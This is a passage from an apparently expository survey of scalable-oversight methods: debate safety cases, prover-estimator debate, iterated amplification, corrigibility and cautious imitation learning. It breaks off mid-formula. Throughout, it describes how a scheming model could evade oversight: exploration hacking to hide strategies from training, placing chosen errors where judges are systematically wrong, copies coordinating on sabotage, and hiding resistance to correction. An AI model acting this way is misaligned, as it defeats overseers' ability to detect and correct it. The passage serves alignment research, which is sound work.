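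Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, much as Christiano separates low-stakes problems from catastrophes. Monitoring after the fact can limit reversible harm, but irreversible harm has to be blocked in advance. METR reviewed part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an estimate of k based on published incidents alone may be too low.

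## Training honest systems by debate

Retraining corrects a system only if the training signal scores its decisions correctly, and people may be unable to score the work of a system more capable than they are. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to produce an accurate signal. One model answers a question, another attacks the answer, and a less capable judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. If false answers are harder to defend than true ones, models that learn to win should also learn to be honest.

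At the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show to rely on this. Their example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for about 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. The argument makes four claims, in which honesty means giving correct answers:

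1. Training reaches an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better with any other policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

The claims about equilibrium and deployment both assume that learning is fast enough. The debaters have to learn near-optimal play from judged debates before the company deploys the system. After deployment, when the agent's work changes, the agent has to learn from debates about its recent actions before its errors exceed ε.

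### Has training reached equilibrium?

Buhl and colleagues would check that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Passing these checks would support at most a local equilibrium, in which small changes don't help either debater. To argue that training can find a global equilibrium, they point out that algorithms can solve tabular Stackelberg games in polynomial time. In these games, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, and the game is small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence, since debate between language models is not tabular. They also warn that debate may have "bad constants or exponents". For example, a model may know from long experience that an experiment is flawed, but need a huge tree of claims to prove it.

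In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether debate training converges. They trained one model to play both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Because a steady win rate could mean that both players were improving together, the researchers matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of the training run and the solver after about 40 percent, with no clear sign that the two kept adapting to each other without improving overall.

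With a critic, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 percent, whereas without one it peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. But the same model reached 77.3 percent when a program checked its answers, so debate training had settled while the model still made errors it could have learned to avoid. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because stable training required a learning rate one quarter as high. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured.

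### Strategies that training never sees

Reinforcement learning strengthens strategies that a model tries. If a debater uses an excellent argument only once in a billion debates, a run of ten million will almost certainly not include it, and the reward will level off just as it would if the argument didn't exist. More data of the same kind won't reveal the difference, as with the machine that is safe until day N. Having players from different stages of the same run debate each other doesn't help either, because none of them uses the argument.

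A model might deliberately avoid a strategy, which is called exploration hacking. For example, it might avoid a counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it and reveal it to people. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to underperform selectively could resist reinforcement learning on some tasks while performing normally on related ones.

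Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that a model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. They don't know how to get such guarantees, and call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking. But this test relies on the opponent exploring during the extra training, and a model that deliberately avoids a strategy may keep avoiding it.

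Kenton and colleagues found that training could override an instruction to give wrong answers, with accuracy recovering to nearly its usual peak. They describe this as a relatively mild test. A model that follows such an instruction imperfectly still gives some correct answers for training to reward, but training can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debaters who do their best may still be too slow. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

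Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which one amounts to factoring x, which nobody knows a fast general method for. If the opponent guesses an interval each round and the debater splits it into ten again, the chance that the opponent's choice still contains the factor after six rounds is one in a million. Training would therefore reward the lie in all but about one in a million debates.

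A long enough search would find the flaw, but with realistic computing power, the best strategy may be a dishonest one. The claim that equilibrium means few errors therefore also depends on how quickly the search finds flaws.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in the prover's argument. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, human judgement settles a simple claim directly. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction of the error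 correctly, and loses if it didn't.

In the prime example, the estimator can give each of the ten subclaims a 90 percent chance of being true. A prover who can't factor x can only pick one at random and say that 90 percent is too low. If a judge settled that subclaim immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 once in ten. The obfuscated argument therefore gains the prover nothing on average, even though neither side has found the flaw.

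The drawback is that an estimator can also spread small doubts across a true argument. The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. An argument is stable with constant s if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability s × e of being wrong. If two-thirds of 99 studies support a drug, the claim that a majority support it has an s of about 4. If a proof has 99 steps that must all hold, s is 99, because a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to a 99 percent chance that one of them is wrong. An honest prover may lose with an unstable argument, so the protocol rejects some true answers. Safety doesn't depend on stability, because the estimator can still beat false arguments on average. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version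 corrects it.

Under the corrected theorem, "approximate equilibrium" can be a very demanding condition. Suppose s is 4 and arguments are five levels deep. The available reward grows fourfold each round, reaching 1 in the last, while a correct opening answer earns only 1/4^6, or about 0.00024. To guarantee that fewer than 0.1 percent of answers are wrong, the theorem requires each debater's average reward to be within about 0.00000005 of the best it could get. A training curve that looks flat is no evidence that the debaters are this close. The theorem also requires that stability and the prover's ability to answer its own subclaims each fail on no more than about one question in 20 million. Real training may do better than this worst-case guarantee, but nobody has proved that it does.

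The proof also doesn't show how to train the estimator. It constructs one by gradient descent, using the same √T regret bound as Christiano's argument, but each step needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. So a good estimator exists, but training may not find it in reasonable time. The bound on its size grows eightfold with each additional subclaim. The construction works only for a fixed prover, so in training the estimator has to adapt as the prover learns.

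*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these difficulties. In its protocol, the opponent wins at once if s exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose a prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of the 66 claims must then be false, so a random pick finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, so the opponent doesn't need a new strategy each time the prover changes.

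Over five levels, a false answer loses at least one debate in 4^5, or 1,024. About 7,100 debates would catch it with 99.9 percent probability, whereas checking every branch would take 99^5, or 9.5 billion, human judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it can learn how human judges decide only by asking them questions. Training still requires many debates, because a lie may lose less than 0.1 percent of them.

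The judge's time is a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge needs to inspect only about 43 bits of the debate for a problem solvable by a circuit with a trillion gates. This result assumes the debaters already play well.

### How often to retrain

Good play in training may not last in deployment, because the agent's tasks may change or it may have behaved well only to get through training. Buhl and colleagues therefore continue the game during deployment. Debaters argue over every answer and action, and developers retrain the model on the results every k steps. The sketch's only guidance on setting k is that updates must be frequent enough to prevent significant departures from equilibrium, and that developers need an effective way to update several copies of the model.

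The required frequency depends on how fast the error rate drifts. Suppose training achieves an error rate of 0.05 percent, ε is 0.1 percent, and new research topics raise the error rate by 0.01 percentage points every 1,000 answers. The rate then reaches ε after 5,000 answers. Even with a perfect judge, the developers would need about 36,000 answers to distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.05 percent at odds of 1000 to 1. They therefore can't wait for clear evidence of drift and have to choose k in advance from an estimate of how fast drift might happen.

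Each round of retraining also has to bring the model back close to equilibrium. For finished papers, Buhl and colleagues add a checker model, which is trained until it converges and has its own exploration guarantees. If reaching equilibrium is slow, it delays every paper.

Frequent retraining doesn't remove all errors either. To account for the errors that remain at equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues add a term ρε′T to Christiano's O(ρk√T) bound. Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, and T is the number of decisions. In the earlier example, where a decision can cost $100, an error rate of 0.1 percent allows a further loss of $10 million over 100 million decisions, and this loss grows in proportion to T.

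### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose an agent gives 100,000 answers, spread evenly over 1,000 papers, and 100 of the answers (0.1 percent) are wrong. Suppose also that five wrong answers in a paper can make its conclusion dangerously false. If the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one paper contains five or more is about 7 in 100,000. With the same error rate, an agent that chooses where to make its errors could make the conclusions of 20 papers dangerously false, perhaps all on the same safety method.

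Training removes the mistakes that judges catch, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that judges miss. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training, but a scheming system could place harmful outputs wherever judges are systematically wrong.

Experiments suggest that judges have such weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective puzzles. Speeches that used tactics such as jargon, extra length or fallacies shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them, whether or not that side was right. Of the manipulated debates, the researchers kept only those that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tactics may be smaller.

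Debate can still help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, which matters because the safety case uses a model to simulate human judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate improved AI judges' verdicts in three of five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

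An agent may also cause harm without giving a wrong answer, and an error rate doesn't capture this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed mathematically that a debater can win with acceptably accurate reports while using small choices among them to pursue another aim. Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about papers that mislead without saying anything false.

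### Requiring many bad actions

Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming the worst about every error. They choose a setting in which sabotage requires at least Z bad actions in one run, and argue that an agent with error rate ε can't take that many. In their example, Z is five and a run produces one paper with 100 answers, which contains 0.1 errors on average.

This works only if ε limits the errors in each run. If ε is an average over 1,000 runs, the agent could make no errors in 980 of them and five in each of the other 20. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for the agent to plan across runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They would do so if they all tended to make errors only in papers about one monitoring method.

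Their other safeguard is to debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If each debate has an independent 10 percent chance of missing the sabotage, all five debates in a set of five will miss it once in 100,000 times. But if the sabotage exploits a weakness that the judge has in every debate, repeating the debate adds little protection.

Buhl and colleagues concede that the argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a few bad actions, or even one, can be disastrous. Retraining comes too late in these settings, and a small error rate is no longer tolerable. For a 99 percent chance of no errors in 100,000 answers, the error rate would have to be about one in ten million, 10,000 times lower than 0.1 percent. In prover-estimator debate, this reduction would increase the bound on the estimator's size by a factor of 100 million.

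They think that the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, and that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. They hope to extend it by training on actions that a system is considering but hasn't yet taken. They also suggest that early, carefully contained systems could do alignment research in a setting that really is low-stakes, which would help developers prepare for more dangerous systems.

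## Iterated amplification: supervising a learner that keeps improving

Iterated amplification uses each version of a model to help a person supervise the next one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone. One of the paper's examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Developers could train a model on how such systems turn out, but each data point would take ten years to arrive.

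In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the model, and the model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. The person can then answer harder questions with copies of the improved model. The method is safe only if the supervision stays accurate as the model improves, so its safety depends on how fast two learners can track changing targets.

### How the training works

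Call the person H and the model X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H receives a question and asks X a series of subquestions, then gives a final answer. The developers record each of H's decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, with copies of X, answers far more questions than a person would have time for.
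4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly, without any subquestions.

Suppose the question is where an item ends up after 40 repetitions of the same shuffle. H can ask X where the item is after 20 repetitions, then where an item in that position goes after 20 more. X learned the answer for 20 from pairs of answers for 10, and so on down to a single shuffle, which H can look up.

X initially answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the easiest questions. X learns those, which lets H answer slightly harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target, since H with several copies of X should always be somewhat better than X alone. X can still learn when this advantage is small, for example when ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one.

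Some human-AI teams have answered questions better than either people or models alone, but *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on oversight, notes that other researchers found that the benefits of such teams depend heavily on the task.

### Two races

H′ has to learn how H reacts to X's answers, and those answers change as X improves. Early in training, most of them are nonsense that H ignores. Later, most are right, and H has to use them while watching for subtle mistakes. An H′ trained only on early records will discard good answers, while one trained only on records from a period when X was reliable may accept bad ones. H therefore has to supply new decisions throughout training, and H′ has to learn from them before X changes again.

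X has to learn the combined answers before its remaining errors spread. If it is often wrong about 20 shuffles, the answers about 40 will be wrong even more often, and X will then learn to reproduce those errors.

Developers can make the target change more slowly. Christiano and colleagues answered subquestions with an average of X over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, rather than the newest version of X. Early tests suggested that this made training more stable without slowing it much.

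### The experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five problems that ordinary algorithms can solve. These were repeating a shuffle of 64 items, working out a variable's value from a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the root of a tree. They replaced the human with a hand-written program that could split up each problem.

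Learning from H took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to this program, depending on the problem. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification took somewhat more training steps than direct training and about twice as much computation per question, but it reached similar accuracy without using any correct answers to the full problem.

H′ therefore kept up easily, but it only had to learn a short, fixed program. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. The experiments don't show whether people can usefully break down real problems, or whether a model can learn to imitate them doing so. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, called the idea preliminary and said that no human had yet provided the training signal.

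X also had an easier time keeping up than it would in practice, because the developers made the problems larger only when X could reproduce at least 85 percent of its training answers. Errors carried over from easier questions to harder ones, and the team's accuracy at a given depth was slightly below X's accuracy one level down. But X kept practising the easier questions, so those errors shrank over time. That works when H can look up the answers to the easiest questions. If H is wrong about some of them, more practice won't remove the error.

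### Regret against a moving target

The regret bounds in the section on retraining compare a learner with one fixed policy. Dynamic regret compares it with a different target in each round, which is closer to X's situation. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) points out that no algorithm can keep dynamic regret small in general, because the target could jump to a new place every round. Bounds on dynamic regret therefore depend on the path length P, the total distance the target travels.

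The earlier proof for gradient descent needs only one change. With the same symbols as before (diameter D, steepest slope G, step size η and T rounds), the squared distance between learner and target starts at no more than D², and excess losses use it up. When the target moves a distance δ, it can add up to 2Dδ to the squared distance, so over all rounds it adds at most 2DP. The total excess loss is then at most (D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the best step size makes this

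G√(T(D² + 2DP)).

If P is zero, this is the familiar DG√T. The best step size depends on P, which a developer can't know in advance. According to *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020), Zinkevich's original analysis gave a regret of order (1 + P)√T for a constant step size, and the 2018 paper lowered this to √(T(1 + P)), which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case.

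If the target moves the same distance v in every round, P equals vT, and the bound on average excess loss approaches G√(2Dv) instead of zero as the number of rounds grows. With D and G equal to 1, this limit is about 0.014 for a target that moves 0.0001 per round and about 0.14 for one that moves 0.01.

H′ faces a similar problem because its examples go out of date. If it learns from only a few recent decisions by H, chance errors are large, but older decisions reflect an X that no longer exists. Let m be the number of recent examples, d the VC dimension of H′'s hypotheses (a measure of their complexity), and Δ the most the correct behaviour can change from one example to the next. Chance adds an error of about √(d/m), and out-of-date examples add about mΔ. The best choice of m gives a total error of order (dΔ)^(1/3), and *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*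 (2024) reports that this rate is tight.

Suppose d is 10, H makes 100 decisions a day, and X's progress changes the right prediction in 0.1 percent of cases each day. Then Δ is 1 in 100,000, the best window is about 4,600 decisions, and H′ is wrong about 4.6 percent of the time, ignoring constants. If X improves ten times as fast, the error rises to 10 percent. To halve that error, H would have to make eight times as many decisions a day, or X would have to change at an eighth of the speed. A real H′ would be a large neural network, for which d is far greater than 10, so these figures show only how the error scales.

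H′ doesn't need the drift rate in advance, since *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives a method that adapts to any rate. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) gets the same cube-root dependence on Δ with an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers, even when some labels are wrong. But with either method, some error remains as long as the target keeps moving.

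X's answers also become part of the data for the next round, so X changes what it is trained on. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews research on models that shift the data they will later learn from. For losses that curve enough everywhere, retraining converges to an end point, a model that further retraining doesn't change, if s < γ/β. Here s is how far the data shift for a given change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the end point by at most sβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold, but if it is 0.95, the guaranteed reduction is only 40 percent. If the model shifts the data abruptly, there may be no end point, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows with an example. Even when retraining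 converges, the model's answers may still be wrong.

### How fast models are changing

Within one training run, developers can pause X until H′ catches up. They are less likely to pause if competitors' models keep improving, so the pace of the whole field matters too. METR measures this pace by time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

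That is a tenfold increase per year, or about 4.5 percent per week. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the security incidents described earlier. At METR's rate, time horizons nearly quadruple in that time, so an overseer who learns this slowly would be correcting faults in models far behind the newest ones.

The trend seems solid, at least for these tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going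 from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Progress on real work may be slower than METR's benchmark suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied.

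METR's estimate also doesn't measure how quickly models learn to supervise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on the tasks in METR's update that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If models improve faster at doing tasks than at judging them, copies of X will be least useful to H where H most needs help.

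The time horizon can't substitute for v or Δ in the bounds above either. A model could double its horizon while a good supervisor's responses hardly changed, or change its behaviour completely without becoming more capable.

### When errors compound

Christiano had already raised the problem of compounding errors in 2016. Suppose each call to X fails with probability ε, a combined answer uses ten calls, and any failure spoils it. The combined answer then fails with probability about 10ε. If X learns to imitate such answers, the next round starts with an error rate of about 10ε. An initial error rate of one in a million therefore reaches about 10 percent after five rounds.

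He proposed adding a step he called reliability amplification. In the simplest form of this step, the system produces three combined answers and takes a majority vote. If each answer fails independently with a small probability p, at least two fail with probability about 3p². Substituting 10ε for p gives an error rate of 3(10ε)², or 300ε², after each full round.

The result depends on whether ε starts above or below 1/300, or about 0.33 percent. An initial error rate of 0.2 percent falls to 0.12 percent after one round, 0.04 percent after two and 0.006 percent after three. An initial rate of 0.5 percent rises to 0.75 percent after one round and 1.7 percent after two. X's error rate therefore has to be below the threshold before anyone builds on X. An overseer would have to check about 5,900 answers to establish, at odds of 1000 to 1, that the rate is 0.2 percent rather than 0.5 percent.

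Majority voting also requires the good answers to match, but most real questions have several acceptable answers. Christiano therefore suggested letting three copies talk, propose an action each, and then vote on which proposals they approve of. If one copy is bad and the others can't tell, the group picks the bad proposal a third of the time. Since there is about a 3ε chance that one of the three is bad, the failure rate is ε, the same as for a single copy. The vote therefore helps only if the good copies recognise good proposals better than chance. For tasks with many steps, they also have to agree on a common plan, because otherwise the group is committed to the plan of whichever copy proposed the first step. The scheme fails if a bad copy is much more capable than the others, since it can steer the discussion.

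All this discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the question, so reliability amplification makes the system less capable. Suppose it improves reliability by a factor R and costs an amount Δc of capability, while ordinary amplification worsens reliability by a factor R′ and gains Δc′. Christiano's condition for overall progress is

Δc′ / log R′ > Δc / log R.

In other words, the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost in regaining that unit. Suppose ordinary amplification makes errors ten times as common and gains 2 units of capability, while a vote makes errors a fifth as common and loses 1 unit. The condition then holds, because seven rounds of amplification gain 14 units and the ten votes needed to restore reliability lose only 10. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some real procedure would meet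 the condition.

The calculation also assumes that the three answers fail independently, which is a strong assumption for copies of the same model. Suppose a tenth of the failures come from weaknesses that all three copies share. Those failures pass every vote. They make up a tenth of 10ε, so the error rate after each round is at least ε, however small ε is. Using different models would help only if their weaknesses differed.

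Christiano's proposal needs a low failure rate on every question, not just on average, as one commenter pointed out. If X fails 60 percent of the time on some type of question, a majority of three independent copies fails 65 percent of the time. Errors may be less serious if X learns by reinforcement instead of imitation. An overseer who is wrong 1 percent of the time shifts the average reward by at most 0.01, so X would still have a reason to avoid very bad actions.

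### Do nearly aligned systems correct themselves?

Voting treats each answer as either good or bad, but a system's goals could also drift slightly in every round. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano explained why he didn't expect small drifts to add up. He calls a system corrigible if it helps its overseers notice and correct its mistakes, stay informed and keep control. Most agents would try to build successors that share their own goals, including any distortions. A corrigible agent would instead help its overseers fix the distortions, because it knows they would want its understanding of their preferences to improve.

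On this view, developers only have to get close to the target, because corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction". Christiano compares successive systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, who slide back after a small misstep, whereas walkers on a balance beam would fall off. Amplification may make a system's values drift, but the system will help correct the drift unless it is large enough to disrupt corrigibility.

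This is also a rate assumption. Suppose distortion starts at zero, and each round removes 20 percent of it and adds 1 new unit. The distortion then levels off at 5 units. If the system stops helping only when distortion reaches 10, the process is stable. But if each round adds 3 units, the distortion rises toward 15 and passes 10 in the fifth round, even though the system has been helping until then. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Christiano called his argument "not at all formal" and said that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures of robustness, where a system behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs.

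The 2025 forum post *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that the correction will stop too early. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that a ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Tests quickly reveal leaks and poor handling, but once the builders have fixed those, further tests on the lake can't show how the ship would fare in a storm. Developers can similarly fix the faults they see in an AI system, but the system may later learn more about its own goals, redesign parts of itself or gain more freedom, and then behave in ways that no test revealed. Training against a visible fault may also hide it without removing its cause.

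According to the post, a willing system doesn't solve this, because the system, like its developers, can only speculate about its future behaviour. The machine from the first section that is safe until day N poses the same problem.

One reply is to take the system through every change slowly and correct it along the way. The post's author expects this to fail, because a system that discovers it would rather not accept correction may be capable enough to hide that. A commenter asked why the system couldn't notice a problem while it was still willing to report it. The author agreed that this could happen with gradual changes, such as learning how little the overseers know, but thought most realisations would be sudden. Another commenter replied that people often lose their religion in stages and have doubts long before they leave.

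The post gives a good reason not to treat a long run of successful corrections as evidence about conditions that haven't occurred yet. Its stronger conclusion, that this approach is almost certain to fail, is less well supported. The author reaches that conclusion by imagining ways a system might pass every test and still have the wrong goals, and acknowledges that this method could overstate the risk.

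### Weak models supervising strong ones

More recently, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well a supervisor can oversee a stronger system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop a usually stronger opponent. The guard judged a debate, looked for a hidden flaw in a program, searched for the traitor in the party game Mafia, or tried to prevent an AI system from escaping in a simulated story. The paper rates the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning ten games out of eleven.

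Stronger models were better guards in most of the games. In debate and the escape story, stronger opponents did hardly any better than weak ones. The program game was less encouraging. Opponents gained more from general ability than guards did, mainly because stronger models wrote more hidden flaws that worked, although those flaws weren't any harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if each model supervised a slightly stronger one, which would become the next supervisor. Supervision has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a final model 400 points stronger than the first supervisor, the calculated success rate with the best number of steps was 51.7 percent for debate, where guessing gives 50 percent, and 9.4 to 13.5 percent for the other games.

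Their formula shows why smaller steps don't always help. Suppose a guard beats an opponent of equal general strength ten times out of eleven, ability helps both sides equally, and the final model is 800 points stronger than the first guard. Supervising it directly succeeds 9 percent of the time. Four equal steps raise this to 33 percent, but 20 steps bring it back to 9 percent, because even an easy step sometimes fails.

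The real figures could be better or worse. The models only role-played deception, the games were simple, and Engels and colleagues treated the steps as independent. They acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead limits what a strong model may do during deployment. It builds on conformal methods, which use past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level. The standard versions require new cases to resemble past ones, so developers would have to recalibrate the threshold as the model changes.

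Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers repeat the process at regular intervals and one failure means permanent loss of control. With an attempt every 3.6 months, METR's doubling time, and a 10 percent chance of failure each time, the chance of still being in control would fall to 50 percent in about two years. For that drop to take 50 years, each attempt could have at most a 0.4 percent chance of failure.

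## An imitator that asks for help until it is sure

In iterated amplification, the model H′ learns to imitate a person, and nobody has proved how soon its imitation is good enough to rely on. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for a more cautious imitator. It gradually takes over decisions from a demonstrator, such as a person, but asks the demonstrator to decide when it isn't sure what the demonstrator would do.

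The imitator learns from the demonstrator's decisions. It has no fixed deadline, because if it learns slowly, it should ask more questions rather than make more mistakes. The extra questions take more of the demonstrator's time.

Earlier theory on imitation assumed an environment that restarts, so that a driving system, for example, would get a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues assume that the environment never restarts, so a single bad decision can change everything that follows. The imitator therefore has to avoid actions the demonstrator would almost never take, even at the start, when it knows nothing about the demonstrator.

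### How the imitator decides

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. A model gives the probability of every action in every situation. Each time the demonstrator makes a decision, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At every step it then does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model is in the top set if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. Developers choose α, which is a small number.
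2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and takes the action with exactly that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose the hospital's system imitates the pharmacist and has two models in its top set. For one prescription, the first model gives a 90 percent chance that the pharmacist approves it, and the second gives 60 percent. The system approves with probability 60 percent, rejects with probability 10 percent, and asks for help with probability 30 percent. If a third model in the top set gave a 100 percent chance of rejection, the system would never approve the prescription without asking for help, however many other models predicted approval.

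### What the theorems guarantee

Let |A| be the number of possible actions, w the prior weight on the true model of the demonstrator, and θ the probability of asking at a given step. Theorem 1 states that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum covers infinitely many future steps, so the imitator must ask less and less often, although it may never stop. If B is the right-hand side, the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most t^(2/3) × B^(1/3). This bound is lower than the t questions asked by an imitator that asks at every step only when t is greater than B.

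According to Theorem 2, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. This is because the reciprocal of the true model's weight behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. It starts at 1/w, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. As long as the true model stays in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator is to take that action.

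This is why α has to be below w; otherwise, Theorem 2 would guarantee nothing. Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but a smaller α makes the bound in Theorem 1 larger. With α at a hundredth of w, that bound is roughly 24 million × |A| / w⁴, so halving w makes it 16 times as large. Halving w adds only 0.69 nats to the ln(1/w) bound for an ordinary Bayesian mixture.

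These powers come from several steps in the proof. If the imitator saw every decision, a forecast that averaged the top n models would have a total squared error of at most 6/w + 3. Each model in the top set makes up at least a share α of the average. If the average is accurate both with and without that model, the model's own error can be at most about 1/α times as large, which multiplies the squared error by 1/α². Comparing the two averages adds a factor of 4. The top set contains at most 1/α models, which contributes another 1/α. Finally, the imitator learns only from steps at which it asks, which adds a factor of θ and turns the squares into cubes. Cohen and colleagues call the proof "fairly circuitous" and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

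Theorem 5 concerns rare events. If something would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator making every decision, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. While the truth is in the top set, the imitator's overall probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. It takes the action by itself with at most the demonstrator's probability, and with probability θ it asks, in which case the demonstrator may choose the action. These factors multiply from step to step. For an event that has probability p under the demonstrator within t steps, the resulting bound is roughly

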